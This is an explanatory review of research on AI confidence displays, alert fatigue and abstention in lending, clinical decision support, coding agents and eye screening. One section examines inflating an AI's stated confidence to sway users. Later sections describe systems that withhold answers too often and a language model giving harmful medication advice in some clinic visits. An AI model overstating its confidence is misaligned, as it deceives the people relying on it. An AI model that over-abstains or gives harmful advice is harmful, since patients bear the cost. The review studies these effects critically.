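Giving people less information can lead to better decisions because they tend to discount weak advice. Suppose approving a loan application is the better choice whenever the AI's score is above 50%, and an application scores 58%. A specialist who sees that score may deny the loan because it seems too weak. A specialist who sees only the true statement that the score is above 50% can't tell 58% from 95% and is more likely to approve.

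A 50% threshold was appropriate here because the specialists earned the same $0.10 bonus for approving a good loan as for denying a bad one. A bank that loses much more from a default than from turning away a good customer would need a higher threshold.

The experiment also favoured a simple signal, because the specialists' own judgement did not help to predict repayment once the AI's score was taken into account. Their best policy was therefore to follow the AI every time. The 4-point improvement closed only 40% of the gap to ideal decisions, so they still lost about 6 points by departing from the AI's advice. Radiologists with a patient's history, by contrast, have useful knowledge of their own. They need to know whether the AI's "yes" is strong or weak, because their own knowledge should count for more when it is weak.

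### Advice that adapts to trust

How people respond to a confidence figure also depends on how much they trust the system at that moment. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had participants work through 30 problems with a simulated AI and rate their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. When the AI's diagnosis was correct but differed from a doctor's first diagnosis, the doctor rejected it 68% of the time if trust was low and 40% otherwise. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower.

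The AI then adapted its advice to the user's trust. When trust was 4 or below, it added a short explanation supporting its answer, which reduced rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31% across the tasks and improved final decisions. When trust was above 8, it instead gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. Doctors who saw supporting explanations on every case, regardless of their trust, became less accurate overall.

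When people trusted the AI too much, making them wait 10 seconds before they could respond to its advice reduced overreliance. A 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" made little difference when trust was low. The AI did no extra reasoning during that time.

These results would be hard to reproduce at work. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, which doctors often do not. The system also relied on participants reporting their trust each time. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour alone, the estimates were not accurate enough to identify moments of low or high trust. Each condition also had only 20 doctors.

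### Whether AI should overstate its confidence

If people discount good advice because it sounds unsure, making it sound surer might help. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes a test of this idea by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou. They gave people questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as the period of a painting or whether a passage was sarcastic. For about half the participants, they exaggerated the AI's confidence, for example by turning 70% into 80%. Those participants were about 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the rest, depending on the task. People had tended to ignore advice given with 60% to 70% confidence and were much more likely to change their answers at 80% to 90%.

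The gain depended on the AI being more accurate than the people it advised and on those people using it too little. Its size also depends heavily on how much more accurate the AI is. When a person and an AI disagree on a question with two possible answers, one of them must be right. Suppose the person is right 65% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The AI is then right in 68% of their disagreements, so 100 extra switches to its answer would correct 68 mistakes and lose 32 right answers. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the same 100 switches would correct 56 mistakes and lose 44 right answers.

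Even that overstates the benefit, because people already tend to follow an AI that is highly confident. Exaggerating its confidence mainly leads them to accept more of its weaker advice. On questions where the AI has only a 60% chance of being right and the person still has a 65% chance, the AI is right in about 45% of the cases where exactly one of them is right, and the person in about 55%. The extra switches to the AI's answer therefore do more harm than good.

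This may explain why overconfidence reduced the gain in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Their AI was only 5 points more accurate than the participants, who ignored little of its good advice. If participants were initially wrong on about 35% of the 21 photographs that the AI got right, they had roughly 7 mistakes to correct with its help. They corrected 5.7 of them when the AI's confidence was calibrated. When its confidence was exaggerated, they corrected no more mistakes but gave up 1.4 more right answers.

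Exaggerating an AI's confidence may also stop persuading people once they find out. In the second experiment by Li and colleagues, people who knew that their AI was overconfident rejected more of its correct advice. Srinivasan and Thomason found that low trust was most common among participants with an overconfident AI, who could see its mistakes after each question. That AI was also less accurate than the calibrated one (64% against 71%), so its overconfidence may not have been the only cause.

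Vodrahalli and colleagues limit their proposal to systems that advise people, and say that an AI acting on its own still needs calibrated confidence. A system that defers some cases also needs it, because exaggerated probabilities would push more weak answers above the threshold for answering. When a person must decide every case, the loan experiment offers a more honest alternative to exaggeration. Telling the person that a score is above 50% can keep them from dismissing a weak but useful signal, without giving them a false number.

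Wrong AI advice can do severe damage when people would otherwise have held back. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports an experiment with questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong, which participants could decline to answer. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, participants answered "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. If both accuracy figures are shares of all questions, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. The effect appeared whether participants asked for the advice or just saw it on the screen.

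Because the advice was wrong by design, these figures show how much harm it can do but not how often people would meet it in ordinary use. They also don't show whether displaying low confidence beside each answer would have kept some people saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues found that financial incentives, which rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, led participants to seek and follow the AI's advice less and to answer more accurately. Participants also said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI. The Next Web's report that incentives "barely helped" understates these effects.

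## Alert fatigue and lost attention to repeated cautions

Most experiments on stated confidence last a single session, but people at work may see cautions from the same software for years. Primary care clinicians at one group of New York health centres typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug warnings a year. Each caution takes some attention but most need no action, so people learn to dismiss them quickly and can end up dismissing the few that matter. If alert fatigue also applies to hedges and requests for review, a system that is cautious too often will lose its users' attention even when its caution is justified.

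### Why most flags are false

Software can be good at spotting danger and still raise mostly false flags, because dangerous cases are rare. Suppose 2% of cases are dangerous, and a flag catches 90% of them but also marks 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 cases, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 214 | 786 | 1,000 |

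Only 18 of the 214 flags, or about 8%, are real. Someone who dismissed every flag unread would be right 92% of the time, and a set of ten flags would contain no real one about 42% of the time. People are therefore likely to learn to dismiss flags, especially if the harm from a missed danger appears weeks later or in another department.

Flags that are usually wrong can still be worth having if people keep checking them. If each one takes a minute to check, finding a dangerous case takes about 12 minutes, which is a short time to spend preventing a fatal drug reaction.

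Suppose the designers switch to a stricter flag that catches 70% of dangerous cases and also marks 5% of safe ones. It marks 14 dangerous cases and 49 safe ones, so 22% of its flags are correct. If people check every flag, the original finds more dangerous cases (18, against 14). If they check half of the original flags but 90% of the stricter ones, the stricter flag finds more (12.6 on average, against 9). The original is better only if people check its flags more than 78% as often as the stricter ones. Skipping flags causes fewer missed dangerous cases if people can tell at a glance which flags matter.

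### Overridden drug warnings

Most of the clinical evidence comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors of allergies and dangerous combinations as they order a drug. Doctors can usually override the warning and continue. A much-cited review, *Overriding of drug safety alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. Nearly two decades later, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found similar rates. It reviewed 44 studies of warnings about drug combinations and calculated an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

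Doctors may have good reasons to override a warning, such as a plan to monitor the patient, so a high override rate does not prove fatigue. In the example above, a perfect reader would override 92% of flags. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study of primary care, judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, which leaves about 158 that were not. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the appropriate share ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Because this share varies so widely, the override rate alone is a poor measure of how many important warnings doctors miss.

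Researchers have also been vague about what counts as fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a working definition. They propose looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which warnings about drug combinations had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. They would expect similar override rates for every type of alert if doctors had simply stopped paying attention. The doctors may instead have underestimated the danger of those combinations, in which case stating the severity more clearly would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

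The effect on patients is even less certain. Only five of the 44 studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues assessed clinical outcomes.

### Repeated reminders and workload

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, where people receive too much information to separate the useful alerts from the rest. The other is desensitisation, where people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The data covered about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug warnings received by 112 clinicians at New York health centres between 2010 and mid-2013. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug warnings.

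For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders they had already received about the same patient that year.

If extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, adding more eventually achieves nothing. Suppose clinicians accept 20% of reminders when they get three per visit. A 30% drop for each extra reminder gives the following results.

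| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Reminders accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 57 |
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 5 | 10% | 49 |

The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit, close to the point where the total starts to fall. But the study compared clinicians without changing how many reminders any of them received, so it cannot establish the cause. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which fits poorly with simple overload.

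Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits a year were no less likely to accept alerts. This is weak evidence that workload doesn't matter, because annual totals don't measure how busy a clinician was when an alert appeared.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation to six newly introduced reminders, as acceptance did not fall steadily over time. Six is a small number, and they cite an earlier study that did find it, with responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

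The most practical finding is that about a quarter of reminders and nearly a third of drug warnings were repeats. A clinician who has already considered a warning may be right to ignore it the second time. Removing such repeats would save clinicians' attention with little risk, as long as the software showed the warning again when the patient's condition changed.

### The Epic sepsis model

Machine learning has not removed the base-rate problem. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that makes hospital record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Several outside evaluations, including one that Andrew Wong and colleagues published in 2021, found that it performed poorly. Such models are commonly measured by the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it, so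 random guessing would give 0.5. On this measure, outside tests of the Epic model gave results from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Depending on the health system, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% of those flagged by the second.

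The new model is clearly better, but most of its flags are still false. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of patients in the analysis had sepsis, close to the 2% in the example above. The model wrongly flagged only about 4% of patients without sepsis, but just 20% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so the burden is heavier if every alert is counted separately. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours would greatly reduce the total, but it would not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure how staff responded, so their results show that fatigue is likely under these conditions but not that it occurred.

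The second version also gives no usable early score for some urgent cases. Epic recommends disregarding scores from the first hour of care unless a blood count is available, because early scores vary too much. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria during that hour without a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand. The figure was between 10% and 20% at the other three health systems.

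The improvement has reached only some hospitals. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### False alarms and misses

In a 1997 review of how people use and misuse automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Pilots and plant operators, for example, sometimes switched off warning systems that had sounded too often for no reason.

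Later experiments distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on with other work while it is silent. In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had people perform a tracking task while an imperfect automated aid helped them monitor a system. False alarms damaged both compliance and reliance, while missed dangers appeared to damage only reliance. The aid prone to false alarms also hurt overall performance more than the one prone to misses.

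If the result holds for systems that ask for review, needless requests would harm attention more than confident errors do, but that would not make them more harmful overall. A participant who misses an event in a laboratory simulation loses some points, whereas a missed case of sepsis can kill, so hospitals may be right to accept many false alarms to prevent one miss.

Evidence from hospital wards is consistent with the laboratory work. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Frequent alerts that needed no action were associated with slower or weaker responses, and some nurses deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms. A lack of reported fatigue can also reflect disuse. One participant in the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing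 Factors in Hospitals* said that the hospital's alerts caused no fatigue because staff did not rely on them.

### From alerts to requests for review

An alert is easier to ignore than an abstention, because an alert warns that a particular thing may be wrong, while an abstention leaves the user without an answer. A doctor can dismiss a drug warning and carry on with the prescription, but if the system gives no diagnosis, somebody still has to make one. When a system fully defers a case, the reviewer may hurry or fall behind, but has to make some decision.

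Cautions resemble alerts more closely when people can continue without acting on them. A hedge or disclaimer requires no action, and a "please review" flag beside a finished answer may require only a click. The best direct evidence on such flags comes from coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. Anthropic's Claude Code used to require the user's permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

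Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands were probably safe, just as most drug warnings may be reasonable to override. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

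The decline is consistent with fatigue, but even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. Some may already have been in the habit of clicking through prompts, and others may not have recognised the danger. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage their own projects. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for example by working faster.

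Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told the software not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A system that asks too often can therefore end up with less human oversight than one that asks rarely. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check.

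Claude Code users rejected 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One explanation is that users examine plans more closely because plans arrive less often and give them something substantial to judge. But plans may also contain more to disagree with, so the gap does not measure attention alone.

When a chatbot puts a medical disclaimer such as "consult a doctor" under every answer, readers can't use it to decide which answers to check. If 2% of all answers are dangerous, then 2% of the answers with the disclaimer are dangerous too. The disclaimer may still remind people of a general limit or protect the company legally.

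The experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier doesn't show whether people also stop noticing such disclaimers over time. A phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree less with medical answers, but the experiment covered only one session. A direct test would follow people over many questions, showing some a disclaimer on every answer and others a disclaimer only on the less reliable answers, and measure how often each group followed wrong answers that carried the disclaimer. Without such a test, alert fatigue and the permission prompts are reasons to suspect that constant hedging wastes attention, but neither shows how large the effect would be.

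### Coloured warnings at Penda Health

One way to save attention is to interrupt people only for serious problems. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tried this with AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' work. An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians used that version in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations.

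*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the redesigned version, which runs in the background and checks the record whenever a clinician finishes an important part of it. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to open. A red pop-up marks a serious concern that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they do not have to follow the advice.

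Penda had to adjust the design repeatedly. At first, gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts too often, so the team made the standard for those gaps more lenient but kept missing vital signs as a reason for a red alert. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check and another pop-up, until engineers fixed the problem. Early versions also showed nothing when the software found no problem, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. The green tick solved this by showing that the check was complete.

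From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The tool ran silently for the other half, which let the researchers record the warnings those clinicians would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits. The main measure of response was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the record still found a serious problem.

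At first the warnings had little effect, and both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and showed users how their rates compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Penda had also fixed slow responses and made the alerts more reliable, so coaching may not explain the whole drop. In the first month, an infant with low oxygen died after the software had produced several red alerts, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

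Clinicians also learned to avoid warnings. The share of visits in which any part of the record was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% among those with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Red warnings still appeared in more than a third of visits, and clinicians kept responding to them, which suggests that accuracy and follow-up can matter as much as keeping warnings rare.

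The warnings were informative. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Errors were common in these clinics, which made it easier for the tool's warnings to be right. Similar accuracy would be much harder to achieve for a danger that affects 2% of patients.

During the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Their median visit lasted 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Using the difference in medians as a rough guide, preventing one diagnostic error takes about an hour of extra clinician time, though some treatment errors are also prevented in that hour. Some clinicians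 still complained of alert fatigue, and one said that prescribing an injection triggered a red alert even after they had recorded that the patient could not keep medicine down. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A later randomised trial had less favourable results. In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* on 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Experts did more often rate the diagnoses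 and treatment plans recorded with the tool as appropriate.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought only 28.4% of these decisions were justified. False alarms cannot explain most of this weak response, because most of the alerts were sound. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason, but lack of time or unavailable medicines may also have contributed.

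Sorting alerts into tiers can also leave the lowest tier with almost no effect. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they marked, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%, or 517 prescriptions from more than 52,000 reminders. Some of the mandatory alerts' success may come from being hard to bypass rather than from attracting more attention.

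Getting people to follow more advice helps only if the advice is good. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of a language model that advised clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics. The model gave actively harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters, most often about medication, and clinicians fully or partly adopted it in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

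## Who bears the cost of a non-answer

When a system gives no answer, the burden often falls on people who never used the software, such as a patient who has to travel or the staff at the next clinic. A needless alert, by contrast, takes a few seconds of the clinician's time to dismiss. The developer seldom sees the burden of a non-answer. A wrong diagnosis lowers the product's published accuracy, but a case that the system declines is usually left out of the calculation.

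Even a careful developer therefore has a reason to build a system that abstains too often, because the earlier formula sets the threshold too high when it leaves out what the patient loses from a non-answer. Regulation did little to correct this in 2020. That year, MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported that US and European standards for approving medical AI focused mainly on accuracy and did not require better outcomes for patients.

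### Eye screening in Thailand and India

That article describes a trial in Thailand of Google software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software could give a result in less than ten minutes and had been more than 90% accurate in tests.

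For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. Its designers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain quality to keep its results accurate. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

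When the software rejected an image, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a rejected image showed no disease, and sometimes wasted time retaking or editing images. These patients were in one respect worse off than before the software arrived, because staff used to send the photograph to the specialist instead of asking the patient to travel.

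In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020), a researcher at Google, explains that the researchers changed this part of the process during the study. Eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside patients' medical records, instead of having all these patients referred to them automatically. Beede reports less unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. The review takes specialists time, but probably less than examining each patient in person would.

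*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a larger Thai study, reports that 31.5% of 7,651 patients got a referral. This figure combines detected disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many trips the rejections caused. Specialists also read every image as a safety check. They identified 84.8% of the cases of sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 91.4% for the software, so sending a readable image to a specialist would not have been safer on that measure.

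The same software has since screened more than 600,000 people in India, where staff try harder to get a usable image. They take up to three photographs of each eye and, if all fail, use drops to widen the pupil. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 images. The software rated 20.9% of them ungradable, while a panel of ophthalmologists rated only 13.1% ungradable. The ophthalmologists could therefore read at least 351 (37%) of the 947 images that the software rejected. Patients were referred even if only one eye was ungradable.

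Brant and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, say the quality cut-off was set to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis that follows. On gradable images, the software identified 97.0% of severe cases and rated the other four as moderate, so those patients got a referral too. But the 97.0% excludes every image the software rejected as ungradable. Brant and colleagues acknowledge that ungradable images impose "significant costs on both patients and health care systems", and say each institution could in principle adjust the cut-off.

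Google has licensed the software to partners that aim to provide 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. If a fifth of those ended without a result, 1.2 million people would need some other assessment.

### Grading poor images instead of rejecting them

A German comparison suggests that software can grade more of these images without missing more severe disease. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) ran two commercial programs on photographs of 1,716 patients at a diabetes centre. Ophthalmologists also examined every patient. One program, IDx-DR, gives no result when image quality is poor. The other, RetCAD, flagged the images of 120 patients as poor quality but graded them anyway.

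The researchers then calculated what would happen if every patient with a positive result or no result went to an ophthalmologist. They tried RetCAD with its standard referral threshold and with a lower one.

| | IDx-DR | RetCAD, standard threshold | RetCAD, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without a result | 571 | 98 | 98 |
| Patients referred | 900 | 369 | 766 |
| Severe cases missed | 2 | 13 | 2 |
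| Moderate cases missed | 16 | 67 | 13 |

Of IDx-DR's 900 referrals, 571 were patients it had not graded because the images were poor (438) or the set of photographs was incomplete (133). With the lower threshold, RetCAD made 134 fewer referrals than IDx-DR and did not miss more severe cases. The comparison somewhat favors RetCAD, because the researchers chose the lower threshold using the same patients. The two programs also differ in ways other than how they handle poor images. Eye drops would have made more images readable, but staff did not use them.

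The study also shows how much a published accuracy figure can depend on the cases it leaves out. IDx-DR detected 90% of moderate and severe cases among the patients it graded, but only 53% among all 1,716 patients. The 53% figure, like the 51.6% figure for the autism device, counts every ungraded patient with disease as a miss. This is right only for a clinic where those patients never see an ophthalmologist.

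Michael Abramoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, commented on the Thai trial in 2020, telling MIT Technology Review that an AI system should fit into a process where people discuss sources of uncertainty rather than simply reject them. In the German clinic, IDx-DR rejected a quarter of patients for image quality alone.

### Whether ungradable images are a warning sign

Automatic referral would be easier to defend if people with ungradable images were more likely to have eye disease. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (Looker, Nyangoma and colleagues, 2012) followed 3,567 people whose first screening images were ungradable and who had no recorded result from an in-person examination. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it, and 28.4% had ungradable images again.

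These people were not a random sample of those screened. Their average age was 72, compared with about 60 for people with a readable first image. But they don't seem to have had more retinopathy. Of those whose second images were readable, 14% had it, compared with 19% of people with readable first images. The rate is uncertain for the 28.4% without a readable second image. If all of them had retinopathy, the share among the 3,567 would be 38% instead of 10%. Some of the retinopathy may also have developed between the two screenings.

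The German data support the opposite conclusion. The published detection rates imply that 130 of the 571 patients IDx-DR did not grade (23%) had moderate or severe retinopathy, compared with 183 of the 1,145 it did grade (16%). Referring all 571 would find one such case for every four or five patients examined, which many clinics would consider worthwhile. The difference may be because the German patients had lived with diabetes for an average of 17 years, while the Scottish patients had only recently been diagnosed. A clinic can't assume that either result applies to its own patients.

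Eye diseases other than diabetic retinopathy can also make an image unreadable. Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023) found in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* that 12.2% of 587 people in Dominica had an ungradable image in at least one eye. They counted all of these people as needing referral because a cataract or corneal damage might have spoiled the image. A patient without retinopathy can still benefit from the referral if an ophthalmologist finds a cataract.

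*Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (Liu, Rajamanickam et al., 2019) cites an estimate that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. That figure may not carry over from one clinic to another, because graders differ in how many images they reject. In the same study, three experts assessed the same 100 cases. The retinal specialist called 3% ungradable, the optometrist 17% and the general ophthalmologist 27%. A grader who rejects nine times as many images as another is probably rejecting many from healthy eyes, and strict software might do the same.

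The reason an image failed matters, and staff can often find it while the patient is still there. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a small model that could check each photograph as it is taken and prompt the operator to retake it if it is unreadable. The model agreed with ophthalmologists about as well as they agreed with one another. If an image is still unreadable after several attempts and eye drops, the problem is more likely to be the eye than a dark room, and the case for referral is stronger.

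### One threshold, unequal coverage

A single cut-off can also affect some groups much more than others. In India, the software rejected images from 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of younger ones, which made older patients more than twice as likely to need another assessment. The ophthalmologists also found older patients' images harder to read, so part of the gap comes from the patients' eyes.

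The answers the system does give can also be unequal. The invented figures below are for a system that assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups and answers only when its confidence is above a threshold that is the same for both groups.

| | Right if it answers everyone | Coverage | Right among its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 80% | 96% |
| Group B | 70% | 40% | 72% |
| Both groups | 80% | 60% | 88% |

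Abstention raises overall accuracy from 80% to 88%, but it also widens the accuracy gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 24, because the system's confidence is a much poorer predictor of which answers are right in group B. People in that group get fewer answers, and the answers they do get are hardly more reliable than before.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found similar patterns in five image and text datasets. One task was to judge how two sentences were logically related. When the system answered only half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the group where it had been lowest, and from 77% to 95% in the next-lowest group. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the lowest-accuracy group fell as the system answered fewer cases.

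A model can learn to rely on misleading clues. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It can then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed. Raising the confidence threshold for answering removes the model's low-confidence answers but leaves these confident mistakes. On the X-rays that Jones and colleagues tested, answering more selectively sometimes improved accuracy slightly for these patients and sometimes reduced it.

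Jones and colleagues had more success when they first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group without abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy in all the groups. This training requires developers to know which group each training case belongs to, and they often don't. The study defined each group by a correct answer and a misleading clue, such as "fluid, no tube", so the results do not show how large the gaps would be between groups such as men and women applying for loans.

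### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

Unequal abstention might also be illegal. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines this under UK law by comparing two ways to handle a low-confidence prediction. "Selective abstention" hides the prediction from the decision-maker. "Selective friction" shows it with its confidence, as a warning meant to make the decision-maker slow down and think.

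One of their examples is consumer credit. Past discrimination has left some groups with sparse or unreliable credit records, so software is likely to be less confident about them. If the lender withholds low-confidence predictions, applicants from these groups go to manual review more often, wait longer, and depend more on the judgement of an individual loan officer.

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits two kinds of discrimination that might apply. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, or a close proxy for one. Apart from narrow exceptions, a lender can't defend it by showing it had a good reason. Delay and extra scrutiny can count as less favourable treatment, but UK courts have traditionally required an "exact correspondence" between the proxy and the characteristic, and low confidence will rarely match a group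 that closely.

Sargeant and colleagues therefore think indirect discrimination would be easier to establish. A claimant would first identify a rule that applies to everyone, here the confidence threshold, and then show that it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The lender could still defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as accurate lending. This defence fails if a less discriminatory method would achieve the same aim, and they argue that friction may be such a method. They conclude that abstention "is not a lawful solution".

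That conclusion is stronger than their argument supports. They accept that whether manual review helps or harms a protected group depends on the facts of each case, and they did not test whether friction leads to fairer or equally accurate decisions. The experiments described earlier had mixed results on accuracy. Clinicians missed more treatments after a system deferred to them, which favors showing the prediction, but radiologists made larger errors when they saw an uncertain prediction. A court would probably want evidence from the lender's own decisions.

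Friction has its own legal risks. A hurried loan officer might treat low confidence as a mark against the applicant, so the warning itself could disadvantage some groups. Sargeant and colleagues also cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in which most people who overrode an algorithm did no better than chance or favoured groups that were already advantaged. That finding weakens the case for both designs, which rely on a person to correct the software.

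Both designs could also conflict with UK data protection law, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. If loan officers examine only the cases with warnings or missing predictions and accept the software's other recommendations without thought, those decisions may in practice be automated. Sargeant and colleagues suggest requiring officers to record why they agreed or disagreed with the software.

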